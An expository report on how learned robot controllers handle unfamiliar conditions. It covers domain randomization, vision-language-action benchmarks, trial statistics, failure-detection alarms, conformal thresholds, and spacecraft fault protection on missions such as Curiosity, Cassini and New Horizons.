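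### Training in many simulated worlds

No simulator matches reality exactly, so engineers often train a controller in thousands of simulations that differ slightly, for example in friction, mass or motor strength. This method is called domain randomization. An early example, *Deep Drone Racing* (2019), varied the lighting, viewpoint, background and gate appearance, and the trained network then worked on a real drone without further adjustment.

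If ξ stands for one set of physical values and J(θ, ξ) is the score that a network with settings θ earns in that world, training looks for the θ that maximises

the average of J(θ, ξ) over all ξ in the chosen range

The controller usually can't measure ξ directly, so it needs behaviour that does well on average across the range. Suppose a simulated rover scores 10 for driving fast on firm ground and −50 for driving fast on slippery ground, where it tips over. Driving slowly scores 6 on both. If 5% of the simulated worlds are slippery, driving fast averages 7, so training favours it. If 10% are slippery, driving fast averages 4, so training produces a rover that drives slowly even on firm ground.

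Ferede and colleagues measured this effect on real drones. They measured the physical values of a drone with 3-inch propellers, then trained four controllers while varying those values by 0, 10, 20 or 30% in either direction. They trained a fifth, general controller on a much wider range that also covered a drone with 5-inch propellers. Each controller flew the smaller drone three times, for 12 seconds each.

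| Variation in training | Gates passed in simulation | Gates passed in real flights | Average real speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 5 to 7 | 6.5 |
| 10% | 46 | 38 to 39 | 7.1 |
| 20% | 43 | 35 to 36 | 6.5 |
| 30% | 41 | 37 | 6.4 |
| General | 42 | 31 | 6.4 |

The controller trained without variation was among the best in simulation but failed on the real drone. Training with 10% variation was enough to prevent this failure. Increasing the variation from 10% to 30% reduced speed by about a tenth, although the 30% controller passed slightly more gates than the 20% one.

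Three flights are too few to measure a crash rate, so the evidence for robustness comes from 1,000 simulated flights per controller. For the larger drone, the crash rate fell from 2.0% with no variation to 0.1% with 30% variation, and the average number of gates fell from 59 to 49.

*Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition* (Xiao, Lyu et al., 2025) reports that robot dog controllers trained under more varied conditions earn lower scores and keep the body closer to the ground, as a precaution against pushes that may not occur.

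Training with variation does not always reduce performance. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a controller trained without variation was slightly slower in simulation than one trained with it, and about as likely to stay upright. On the real bicycle, the controller trained without variation shook violently and fell at once, a failure that the simulation results did not indicate.

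### The range still has edges

Domain randomization protects a robot only against differences that the simulated worlds at least roughly cover. Ferede and colleagues tested the 3-inch drone's controllers on the 5-inch drone in simulation, and even the controller trained with 30% variation crashed in 99.8% of flights. Its training had included thrust values, relative to the drone's weight, of up to about 18.6, while the larger drone's value was 27.1.

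A controller can also leave its training conditions by encountering a kind of physics that the simulator lacks. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) trained a 100-kilogram humanoid with standard randomization, which included varying friction and the mass of each body part by 40%. In 2,048 simulated runs under the training conditions, the humanoid succeeded 94.1% of the time. Widening the ranges by a tenth beyond those used in training lowered this only to 89.5%.

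Cha and colleagues added springiness to the simulated humanoid's joints, which the training had not included. When told to walk at 0.8 metres per second, the humanoid fell or made no progress. On soft, uneven simulated ground with altered feet, all three trained versions fell within six seconds. The real robot also fell with every version when it walked on a 6-centimetre-thick gym mat.

Cha and colleagues were testing a rival method, so they had little reason to get the best out of standard randomization. Their method applies random, changing forces to the joints instead of varying a list of named quantities. It kept the real robot upright on the mat and succeeded in 98.4% of runs with the widened ranges. It handled a wider range of conditions than standard randomization, but with springy joints the simulated robot still reached less than half of the commanded speed.

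*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the robot and its surroundings as accurately as practical, then varying only what remains uncertain during training. This is sound advice for a laboratory, but almost everything about the ground inside a vent on Enceladus remains uncertain. Engineers would have to choose between a narrow range that may exclude the real conditions and a wide one that makes the robot overly cautious.

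### Changing one thing at a time

A vision-language-action model is a controller that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into robot movements. Developers usually start with a network already trained on huge numbers of images and texts, then train it further on recordings of robots.

Many of these models succeed on more than 90% of tasks in LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) repeats the tasks with seven kinds of change. The table gives the results for an ordinary vision-language-action model that *JevVLA* (2026) used as a baseline.

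| What changed | Simulated tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 1,076 | 89% |
| Lighting | 1,142 | 86% |
| Layout of objects | 1,525 | 82% |
| Sensor noise | 1,601 | 82% |
| Wording of the instruction | 1,537 | 80% |
| Camera position | 1,599 | 73% |
| Robot's starting position | 1,550 | 65% |

Each row covers more than 1,000 tasks, so chance alone can explain differences of a few points at most. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes the same pattern, concluding from earlier tests that such controllers are usually more sensitive to the camera and to starting positions than to lighting and background.

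A likely reason is that the controller has learned to link positions in the camera image to arm movements. Moving the camera breaks that link, but changing the colour of the light mostly leaves it intact. In LIBERO-Plus, models misjudged where the target was when the camera position changed. Wording can instead lead a model to the wrong object. When a new instruction described the target as a dark-coloured dish, one model aimed for a packet of cookies.

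The controller at the start of this section, w²VLA, is an extreme case. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that its success rate fell by 1.6 points under new lighting, 21.3 points under a new layout and 78.8 points after a camera move. In the layout test, the system still marked the moved objects correctly but could not adapt its movements well enough to reach them.

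A controller that outperforms another on familiar tests can do worse when conditions change. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), seven models kept only 50 to 65% of their original success rates under changed conditions. AVA-VLA's success rate fell from 95% on unchanged tasks to 50% on changed ones, while CogACT's fell from 94% to 58%.

Success rates can also be lower on a different set of tasks. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) trained four models with 50 demonstrations per task. The models succeeded on 94 to 98% of LIBERO tasks but only 36 to 50% of the simulated kitchen tasks in RoboCasa.

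### Results on real robots

Success rates on real robots are often lower still. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RoboChallenge*, tested five controllers on 30 tabletop tasks with four types of robot arm. The best one succeeded 42.67% of the time and the worst 9%. (The published percentages fit ten runs per task, or 300 for each controller.)

The person who sets up a test can change its result. Yakefu and colleagues report cases where the success rate for the same task, objects and controller swung between 0% and 100%. Some testers who had built a controller themselves found "sweet spots", positions where the robot was more likely to succeed, and kept placing the objects there. The researchers now overlay a reference picture on the live camera view, and testers move the objects until the two match.

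*VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tested seven models in more than 800 real trials. One of them, a smaller imitation learner called ACT, succeeded in 18% of trials under familiar conditions (about 9 of 50) and 8% under changed ones (about 3 of 40). With so few trials, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Generalists and specialists

The Toyota study compares controllers trained on many tasks (generalists) with controllers trained on one (specialists). It is one of the most careful such comparisons because the testers did not know which controller they were running, and each controller faced the same starting positions in random order. The researchers ran each task 50 times on real robots and usually 200 times in simulation.

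The generalist had learned from recordings of more than 500 tasks. On familiar tasks, it was no better than specialists trained from scratch. On real robots, it was worse in three of eight comparisons and indistinguishable in the rest. The researchers later found that they had scaled its training data incorrectly, which may have lowered its results.

The best controllers were trained on many tasks and then trained further on one. Under normal conditions, they clearly outperformed controllers trained only on a single task on 3 of 16 familiar simulated tasks. Under changed conditions, they did so on 10 of 16. Broad training therefore helped more when conditions changed, although success rates still fell on most tasks.

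Generalist training also helped with unfamiliar tasks. A specialist trained from scratch never managed to set a breakfast table on the real robot. A generalist given extra training on only 15% of the specialist's demonstrations got significantly further through the task.

In the RoboChallenge tests, the model π0.5 succeeded 42.67% of the time when trained separately for each task, but only 17.67% when one version had to do all the tasks. This gap overstates the advantage of specialising, because the generalist version had only about 50 demonstrations per task, while up to 1,000 were available for the specialised versions. Student volunteers also trained the generalist, whereas the organisers trained the others. All the versions started from the same broadly trained model, so the result agrees with Toyota's finding that broad training followed by specialisation works best.

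The racing drones show the same trade-off on a smaller scale. The general controller could fly both drones, but on the smaller one it passed 31 gates while the best specialist passed 39.

### How many trials a success rate needs

Many claims about learned controllers rest on ten real trials per task. Suppose a robot succeeds in 8 of 10. Its true success rate could be well above or below 80%, and a common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For a measured success rate p in n trials, the ends of the 95% interval are

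[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96. With p = 0.8 and n = 10, the first part, p + z²/2n, is 0.992, the part after the ± is 0.314, and the divisor is 1.384. The interval therefore runs from 0.678/1.384 to 1.306/1.384, or from 49% to 94%. A robot that fails half the time could plausibly produce this result. Eighty successes in 100 trials would narrow the interval to between 71% and 87%.

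*RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 trials to draw conclusions about a single task. Comparing two controllers takes even more trials. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one requires about 356 independent trials of each controller. It also cites an audit of LIBERO results that found many claimed improvements were not statistically significant.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that the number of objects tested matters more than the number of runs when estimating how well a robot will handle unseen objects. The same was true of the number of rock types for Perseverance's drill. If a robot tries ten kinds of mug ten times each, and always succeeds with eight kinds and always fails with two, the interval for its success rate on an eleventh kind is again 49% to 94%, despite the 100 runs.

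Recent methods are designed to get more information from each trial. In a sequential test, researchers check the results as they come in and stop once the evidence is strong enough, under rules that limit the risk of a false conclusion. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test that needs up to 32% fewer trials than comparable methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to partial scores, so a robot that drops a cup at the last moment gets more credit than one that never moves.

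Researchers can also combine a few real trials with many simulated ones, as in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). Suppose a controller succeeds in 82% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 cases that the researchers also try on the real robot, it succeeds in 80% of the simulated runs and 66% of the real ones. The simulator overestimates success by 14 points, so the corrected estimate is 68%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that pairing trials like this can save up to a quarter of the real ones, but saves none if success in simulation is unrelated to success in reality.

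### Why the next action is hard to forecast

Some controllers can respond to the same picture in different ways. The Toyota controllers start each plan from random numbers and refine them into a movement. This is useful when people have demonstrated several good solutions. If half the demonstrators steered left around a box and half steered right, averaging their paths would send the robot into the box, while picking one side at random avoids it. But an operator cannot know beforehand which way the robot will go.

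Small changes in the input can also have large effects, as the sweet spots in the RoboChallenge tests show. Ordinary software has sharp thresholds too, such as the 40% slip limit that stopped the Mars rover Opportunity, but engineers can find that limit by reading the program. In a neural network, such thresholds depend on a huge number of values at once, and engineers can usually find them only by testing.

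One failure in the Toyota study was especially hard to anticipate. A generalist controller with extra training on turning a cup upside down succeeded in only 33.5% of simulated runs under normal conditions. In 89 of the 200 runs, the robot never left its starting position. It did not freeze like this under changed conditions, which should have been harder.

Some weaknesses are predictable, like that of the hillside robot that fails only on wet slopes. Operators know that a controller like w²VLA depends on the camera, so they can check the camera's position before each task. Tests that change one thing at a time are therefore more useful to operators than a single average score. *Colosseum V2* (2026) includes 19 such changes and a test that combines them all, which matters because a new site rarely differs in only one way.

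More varied training should make some of these failures rarer. When the Toyota researchers trained generalists on larger and more varied collections of recordings, performance on unfamiliar simulated tasks rose steadily. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) found that practising more kinds of task with reinforcement learning also improved results on tasks outside the training. A simpler method that only imitated the robot's own successful attempts did not bring this benefit.

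This is good evidence that variety helps a robot arm with a new household task, but much weaker evidence that it would help a robot on Enceladus, because the unfamiliar tasks still involved ordinary objects under Earth's gravity. Operators also can't tell from better average performance which cases will still fail. To predict those failures, the robot would need a way to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

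### What has flown in space

Most robots in space do not use learned controllers to move. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Space Robot Operations*, describe current systems as a mixture of remote control, fixed procedures and task-specific software, supervised by people on the ground or in orbit. Mars rovers drive themselves, as Wang (2025) notes in *Space AI*, but Perseverance checks the boxes around its wheels using a geometric calculation that engineers wrote, so they can work out why it rejected a path.

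Researchers have tested a few learned controllers in space. In 2025 a team from the US Naval Research Laboratory used one, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, to move a free-flying Astrobee robot inside the International Space Station. Later that year, researchers from the University of Würzburg used another to turn a small satellite in orbit. These tests show that a controller trained on Earth can work in space, but both machines were floating freely, without having to push against soil, ice or rock, and simple laws describe that kind of motion well.

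The vision-language-action models and walking robots in this section have been tested only on Earth or in simulation. Wang cites learned guidance for landings, but that evidence also comes from simulation. Huang and colleagues found 52 studies of more autonomous or adaptive space robots published between 2020 and August 2026, most of them about learning and controlling movements. They warn that methods from Earth do not transfer directly, because low gravity changes how a robot moves, harsh light affects its cameras, and a spacecraft has little computing power to spare. Recordings from real missions are also scarce, especially recordings of failures, which a controller would need in order to learn how to recover.

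## Can a robot recognise a situation it was not prepared for?

A robot can recognise some unfamiliar situations, but its operators mainly need to know whether it is about to fail. Engineers ask whether the input is unlike the training data, whether the robot is unsure of its estimate or next action, and whether the task is about to fail. Any one of these can be true without the other two.

An oddly coloured rock beside a rover's path is unfamiliar but harmless if the rover drives past it. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), a robot trained only with white and grey towels usually failed with an unfamiliar towel, but it could still succeed.

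The sand ripple that trapped the Mars rover Opportunity in 2005 looked familiar, so a system that flags unfamiliar images would probably have missed it. Steve Squyres said only afterwards, in *A Mars Rover's Great Escape*, that "there was something different about this dune".

During one drive in 2019, the rover Curiosity became uncertain of its position, although it was not stuck and its drivers had expected trouble with the sand. Curiosity measures its movement by tracking features in pictures of the ground, which is difficult on plain sand. Rankin, Maimone and colleagues report in *Mars Curiosity Rover Mobility Trends During the First Seven Years* that this method failed 11 times during the drive. The drivers had allowed 10 failures, so the eleventh stopped the rover 2.8 metres short.

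### Limits on physical signals

The simplest alarm compares a measurement with a limit. *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone, 2007) reports that Spirit and Opportunity could check their tilt up to eight times a second and stop if it stayed too high. They could also stop if a motor drew too much current or the suspension bent too far. Curiosity normally stops if wheel slip exceeds 60% in one measurement or 40% in two consecutive ones. Requiring two measurements at the lower limit prevents a brief slip from ending a drive.

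A slip limit works without predicting how much the robot will slip on the ground ahead, which is useful because such predictions can be poor. *Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Cheng, Maimone and Matthies, 2006) reports that models from tests on Earth matched slip on some Martian sand remarkably well, but that slip was extremely difficult to predict on mixtures of rock and loose soil.

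Measuring a rover's real movement from pictures slows it down. Spirit and Opportunity could drive at up to 124 metres an hour while only counting wheel turns, but at no more than 10 while taking these measurements. Each measurement takes Curiosity about 47 seconds, and it usually makes one every metre. It also has a faster mode that checks slip every 20 metres. The team chose that distance based on how deep it was willing to let the wheels dig before the rover detected the slip.

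Detecting a problem late can still limit the damage. Opportunity got stuck again in May 2006 while driving backwards. The Planetary Society's *Mars Exploration Rovers Update* reports that the wheels at one end sank until soil partly covered their hubs, but those at the other end dug in only slightly because the software detected the lack of progress and ended the drive.

### Signals from a learned controller

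Learned controllers need other alarms too, because a robot arm can fail without exceeding any limit on force or current. One method is to train several controllers on the same task and compare their commands. If the commands differ, either some of the controllers are wrong or the task has more than one solution. But controllers trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake, and then no alarm goes off.

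Another method measures how far an input is from the training data. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) uses two neural networks for this. The first has fixed random settings, so its outputs have no meaning. The second is trained to copy those outputs, but only for inputs from successful runs. The score is the distance between the two outputs. It is small for familiar inputs and usually larger for new ones, because the second network was not trained on them.

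Römer and colleagues also measure how uncertain the controller is about its next movement. They ask it for many possible movements and sort them into bins. If a share pᵢ falls into bin i, the entropy is

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy is 1 bit when half of the movements go left around a box and half go right, and 3 bits when they are spread evenly over eight directions. A simple measure of spread could be large in both cases, even though choosing between two good routes does not indicate a problem.

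*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines distance from the training data with a check on whether successive plans agree where they overlap. It uses both because unfamiliar states need not lead to failure, and some failures have no obvious visual sign.

Engineers can also train a failure predictor on past runs that people have labelled as successes or failures. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Bhatt, Scheutz and Topcu, 2026) describes a predictor trained on a controller's internal signals. It also predicts the kind of failure, which could help a robot choose a response. On unfamiliar tasks, its stated limits on missed failures and false alarms held in 86% of runs at best, compared with 21% at best for rival methods. This approach requires recorded failures, and a robot on a new world has none from that world.

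### How well the alarms work

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests several failure-detection methods on the same four surgical tasks, two in simulation and two on a real robot. The tests included 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. In the paper's own method, a network learns from successful demonstrations how the camera view should change after each command. The method raises an alarm when the real view is too unlikely.

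| Alarm signal | Camera | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely result of a command | Wrist | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Same method | Fixed | 46.2% | 0% |
| Same method, without the commands | Wrist | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| Distance from training data | Wrist | 42.2% | 2.5% |
| Disagreement among three controllers | Both | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| General vision-language model | Wrist | 17.8% | 16.2% |

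The best method raised the alarm on average 0.98 seconds after a failure had begun, so it detected failures but did not predict them. A one-second delay is short for a Mars rover, which travels about 4 centimetres in that time, but it may be too long for a robot holding living tissue.

In one group of tests, the researchers made a needle or ring slip in the simulated robot's gripper. The three controllers did not disagree enough to set off an alarm in any of the 40 failed runs, while the wrist-camera method caught all 40. However, the wrist-camera method detected 98.7% of deliberately caused failures but only 87.8% of those that arose naturally, and the lower figure is a better guide to how it would perform outside the laboratory. The researchers also adapted the rival methods themselves and may not have made them work as well as they could.

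Römer and colleagues tried to give earlier warnings with a detector that raised an alarm only when both the input was unfamiliar and the next movement was uncertain. Across five tasks, three simulated and two real, it caught 91% of failures but also stopped 35% of successful runs. The average alarm came after 30% of the longest allowed time, or 18 seconds into a task with a one-minute limit. When either signal was enough to raise an alarm, the detector caught every failure and the average alarm came after 2% of the allowed time, but it stopped 95% of successful runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that an early alarm is of little use if the detector flags almost every run immediately.

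The value of an alarm also depends on how common failures are. Suppose 2 drives in 100 would trap a rover. A detector with the rates Römer and colleagues reported, catching 91% of failures and raising false alarms on 35% of safe drives, would raise about 36 alarms in 100 drives, and only about 2 would be correct. With the surgical detector's rates of 95.6% and 2.5%, there would be about 4 alarms, nearly half of them correct.

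### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Each of these methods produces a score, so engineers have to decide how high it must be to raise an alarm. Conformal prediction sets that threshold from past successful runs. Engineers record the highest score in each run and sort these values in ascending order. With n runs and a target false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the value in position

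(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 runs and a 5% target, this is 100 × 0.95, so the threshold is the 95th score.

This works because, if a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a 5% chance. This holds for any kind of score, however the scores are distributed.

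The 5% is an average over the sets of runs that engineers might have collected. An unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low. With 99 runs, there is about a 2.5% chance that the real false-alarm rate will exceed 10%. With 19 runs, the threshold is the highest score, and the chance rises to about 14%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out the +1 correction in the formula, which also matters for small samples, and therefore treats its false-alarm rate as approximate.

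The calculation uses no failed runs, so it doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch failures. A detector that produced random numbers would also meet the 5% target, and it would catch 5% of failures. In the surgical tests, Huang, Cai and colleagues set nearly all their detectors' thresholds this way with the same 5% target, but the detection rates ranged from 1.6% to 95.6%. Römer and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only the recognition of successes.

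The limit on false alarms also depends on new runs being like the old ones. Römer and colleagues' combined alarm stopped 16% of successful runs with one of the threshold types the guarantee covers, although the targets were between 1% and 10%. A likely reason is that the researchers had deliberately changed the conditions for some of those runs.

This is a serious problem for a robot that has just landed on another world, because it has no successful runs there, and thresholds from Earth may cause constant alarms when everything is unfamiliar. After nine successful drives, the lowest target the formula can support is 10%, and reaching 5% takes 19. Operators would also choose easy ground for the first drives, so a threshold based on them might not suit the harder ground that follows.

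### What a robot can feel

Many hazards lie below the surfaces that cameras show, but a robot can also measure the forces on its limbs, its joint angles, its tilt and its motor currents. On one drive, the Curiosity rover's right wheels were in sand while its left wheels were on firmer ground. Slip reached 78.3%, and the rover began to turn when it should have gone straight. It stopped because its motion sensors measured a turn that exceeded a limit.

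Ono and colleagues want JPL's snake robot EELS to use body sensing as its last safeguard when fog, dust or a lack of visible features causes its cameras and laser scanner to fail. In one scenario, EELS approaches a crater that its cameras have missed. Its front module loses contact with the ground, the robot detects this through its body sensors, and it changes shape to hold on better. The scenario is an illustration of the design rather than a field test. Body sensing also has limits, since a robot that moves by touch alone gradually loses track of its position.

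Body sensors are most useful when their readings are compared with other information. A wheel spinning in loose sand can turn exactly as commanded, so a sensor that counts its turns shows nothing wrong. The rover can detect slip only by comparing those turns with its actual movement. The surgical tests showed the same effect when the researchers altered how the robot responded to its commands. In a needle task, the wrist-camera method caught all 20 of the resulting failures when the commands were included and 11 when they were not.

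A robot can detect a fault by comparing measurements from two sources, but the comparison may not show which source is wrong. Early in Curiosity's mission, the rover's software rejected position estimates from the cameras on three consecutive Martian days because the cameras and motion sensors gave different values for the rover's tilt. Engineers later found that the cameras had been right and the motion sensors had a wrong setting. A third, independent measurement of tilt could have shown which was correct.

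This is why a robot needs some sensors that its normal task does not require. Curiosity doesn't need its navigation cameras to drill a hole, but it has used them to check whether it was sliding while drilling. In one 90-minute period, the software compared pictures 141 times, with an average position error of 1.5 millimetres, and would have stopped the drill if the rover had slipped too far. When InSight's mole stopped making progress, a stone and a lack of friction were both plausible causes. The mole had no sensor to measure directly how far its casing bounced after each stroke. Such a measurement could have helped to distinguish the two causes, although the mole didn't need it to dig as planned.

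### False alarms and missed alarms

Spirit and Opportunity had enough solar power to drive for at most four hours a day, and they usually received commands no more than once a day. A false alarm ten minutes into a drive could therefore cancel the rest of that day's driving. In June 2005, Opportunity was due to make two 25-centimetre moves near the ripple that had trapped it. MarsDaily reports that slip on the first move was 32%, just above the 30% limit, so the rover did not make the second. It did not drive the next day, though it could still make observations.

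Curiosity's alarms and other restrictions prevented or cut short 116 of 738 drives in its first seven years. Most of these cases were not false alarms, and in 26 of them the drive ran until a planned time limit. Operators cleared 81% of the blocks on driving within a day or two, but one lasted 12 days. The rover still covered 91.7% of the planned distance.

A missed alarm can have much worse consequences, as when Opportunity spent 39 days stuck in the ripple. JPL's *Looking Back at 'Purgatory Dune'* (2005) reports that the rover's wheels had dug in by more than 10 centimetres.

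These costs determine how cautious an alarm should be. Let F be the cost of stopping without need, M the cost of failing to stop, and p the chance that the rover is about to get stuck. If stopping prevents the loss, it is worthwhile when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a false alarm loses 1.5 days and a missed trap loses 39, the rover should stop when the probability of a trap is above 3.7%. If getting stuck would end a mission with 1,000 days left, the threshold drops to 0.15%. A rover should therefore accept many false alarms for each real trap.

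People stop paying attention to an alarm that usually signals something harmless. Electrical shorts in Curiosity's power source prevented five drives, and the team then changed the setting for the wheel motors to "ignore". That may well have been the right decision, since engineers could consider what the shorts meant for driving, but the alarm could no longer prevent a drive if a later short was dangerous.

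### Can a robot detect an unknown unknown?

A robot can detect an unknown unknown only if it affects something the robot measures. For example, if firm ground and a thin crust over powder produce identical pictures, an alarm based on pictures alone must go off equally often for both, however sophisticated its software is.

When the pictures differ slightly, an alarm can do slightly better. Any alarm rule amounts to a list of readings that set it off. Its detection rate D is the probability of getting one of those readings on the dangerous ground, and its false-alarm rate F is the same probability on the safe ground. Therefore

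D − F ≤ V

where V is the largest difference between the two probabilities for any possible list. (Statisticians call V the total variation distance.) If V is 5% and operators accept 5% false alarms, no alarm using those readings can catch more than 10% of the dangerous cases.

Once a wheel breaks through the crust, the readings differ much more. Curiosity's average wheel slip was 8.4%, while its highest was 98.7%. A slip alarm can detect that change even if nobody anticipated a crust, but by then the wheel is already in the powder, so the alarm is useful only if the rover can still back out.

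Some damage builds up without affecting the measurements a robot checks against limits. The Curiosity rover had been on Mars for about 490 Martian days when its team discovered damage to the skin of its wheels. Wheel slip and motor current do not directly measure holes in a wheel, so the rover can stay within every limit during a drive while the damage gets worse.

In other cases the robot's data contain evidence of a hazard, but no person or program looks for it in time, as with Spirit's pictures of the crater that trapped it. Better software could catch more of these hazards. A robot would need another sensor, or would have to touch the ground, to detect a hazard that leaves no trace in its data.

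## What should a robot do when something unplanned happens?

A robot that detects a problem should usually stop and wait for help, provided it can survive the wait. A parked rover generally can, but a lander halfway through its descent or a humanoid in the middle of a step can't, so designers need to give them a different response.

### From symptom to safe mode

Fault protection is the set of onboard functions that detect faults and respond without waiting for operators. According to Morgan, JPL reserves it for faults that people on Earth could not handle, or could not handle in time. For example, a valve might fail to close after Cassini starts to repressurise its fuel tanks. Data from Saturn take well over an hour to reach Earth, so the pressure could become catastrophic before the first bad reading arrived.

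Fault protection starts with a monitor, a small program that checks a measurement against a limit. Monitors often have a persistence filter, as Curiosity's slip check does, which waits for several bad readings in a row before triggering a response. Suppose a sensor takes one reading a second and 1 in 10,000 is wrong at random. A monitor that reacts to every bad reading will raise a false alarm about every three hours. If it needs three in a row, false alarms will be about 30,000 years apart, but it will respond to real faults two seconds later. The filter does not help if the sensor is broken and gives the same wrong reading every time.

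The delay can be much longer than two seconds. The routine that Cassini's operators wrote for its 192 power switches checks one switch each second and acts only after finding the same switch tripped three checks in a row, which is about 6 to 10 minutes after the trip. That is soon enough for an instrument that is slowly getting colder, but too late for a fuel tank that is overfilling.

If the symptom persists, the software runs a response. When Cassini's voltage drops too low, its power system isolates all three nuclear generators, switches off nonessential equipment, restores the voltage and turns the essential equipment back on. Once the main computer is running again, it reconnects the generators that still work and puts the spacecraft into safe mode.

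In safe mode, a spacecraft abandons its planned commands, points in a direction that keeps its temperature safe, and usually switches to an antenna that does not need precise aiming. JPL designed Cassini to survive in this state for two weeks. Operators use the time to find what triggered safe mode, work around it and restart the plan.

Fault protection can handle causes that nobody listed because it responds to effects. A short circuit, a command that turns on too many instruments and a fault that no engineer has imagined can all lower the voltage, and the same response may help with each. Benowitz's *The Curiosity Mars Rover's Fault Protection Engine* reports that the rover's software has more than 1,000 monitors but only 39 responses. According to JPL's *Orbiter Puts Itself Into Precautionary Mode*, the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter is programmed to enter safe mode as a precaution when it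 has no more specific response to a condition.

Cassini's software can respond to a loss of commands from Earth without diagnosing the cause. Its command-loss timer counts down for several days and resets whenever a command arrives. If the timer reaches zero, the software treats the spacecraft as unable to receive commands, enters safe mode and waits 15 hours. It then swaps one piece of radio equipment after another, with pauses of five to seven hours in which operators can try to make contact. After almost six days, it switches to the other computer and repeats the process until a command arrives.

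A robot that detects the effect of an unplanned event also needs a response that works against the cause. For example, safe mode would keep a rover warm in a sand trap but would not free it.

### Curiosity's second computer

On 27 February 2013, the Mars rover Curiosity sent its current status to Earth but none of its recorded data. JPL's *Computer Swap on Curiosity Rover* (2013) reports that the rover's computer had also failed to go into its daily sleep. Curiosity has to shut the computer down to recharge its batteries. According to *MSL Sol 200 Anomaly*, an account of JPL's lessons from the fault, errors in flash memory had caused several programs to hang, and the rover could have run out of power within three to six days.

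A watchdog timer should have restarted the computer when several programs hung. The timer counts down to zero and triggers a restart unless working software keeps resetting it. Here the timers were still being reset, so the computer never restarted. Prokop (2024), a software specialist at NASA, notes that a crashed computer is easier to detect than one that keeps running and does the wrong thing.

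Within 16 hours of the first error message, operators bypassed the flight software and commanded a switch to the second computer. The switch put the rover into safe mode, as they expected. It left safe mode on 2 March. *Curiosity rover's recovery moving forward* (2013) describes two software patches the team prepared afterwards, one for the safe-mode procedures. Later that month the rover went back into safe mode for two days, according to JPL's *Curiosity Rover Exits 'Safe Mode'* (2013).

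The second computer was a weaker backup than it seemed, because it had the same software and the same kind of memory. Only 35 days after the fault, Mars passed behind the Sun as seen from Earth, and the team could not send commands for 25 Martian days. If the fault had appeared during that period, the batteries could have run down long before anyone could help.

Investigators traced the errors to one memory chip, which probably had a bad connection or an early defect. Engineers had erased this memory only about 12 times before launch, although the part should survive 100,000 erasures. They got the first computer working again by using only the good half of its memory.

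They also added a timer that limits how long the computer can stay on. The old watchdog relied on an indirect sign of health, and the sign was wrong. The timer monitors the same danger better because it measures something much closer to the harmful effect. It will act if the computer stays on too long for any reason, including reasons nobody has thought of.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

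*Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* (Hayden and Tumer, 2005) defines a critical event as one that must succeed for a mission to reach its goals, such as a landing or the engine burn that puts a spacecraft into orbit. JPL's rule for these events is to continue through any fault that does not threaten the spacecraft's survival. Operators can also disable individual monitors whose responses would be inappropriate.

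Suppose a sensor shows that a lander's engine is overheating, and there is a 30% chance that the engine is about to fail. On a test stand, engineers would shut the engine down, but during the descent a shutdown would make a crash certain, so it is better to ignore the reading.

The Pluto probe New Horizons responded to faults the same way before and during its flyby, except in its use of safe mode. On 4 July 2015, ten days before closest approach, its main computer became overloaded while compressing old data and storing the flyby commands at the same time. The spacecraft switched to its backup computer and entered safe mode. NASA traced the problem to a timing flaw in the commands and found no hardware or software fault. *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (Lakdawalla, 2015) reports that the team gave up 30 of 496 planned observations, none of them required for the mission's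 main goals, and resumed its science programme on 7 July.

The Space Review's *A midsummer classic* explains that the New Horizons team disabled safe mode for the Pluto flyby on 14 July 2015. After a fault, the spacecraft would switch computers, alert operators and keep carrying out its commands. A three-day pause around the flyby would have made it miss its closest pictures of Pluto. Operators could not have intervened in time, because a radio signal took about four and a half hours each way.

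Restarting would take about seven minutes, so the planners scheduled the most important observations twice, at least that far apart. A single restart could then spoil only one of each pair. This protected the observations against a brief fault but not against a broken camera.

Engineers have to define exactly which signals a robot should ignore and for how long. Mars Polar Lander needed to ignore its touchdown sensors while its legs unfolded, and Hayden and Tumer attribute the lander's loss partly to a failure to make this a software requirement. They add that checking the altimeter could have prevented the engine from shutting down about 40 metres above the ground.

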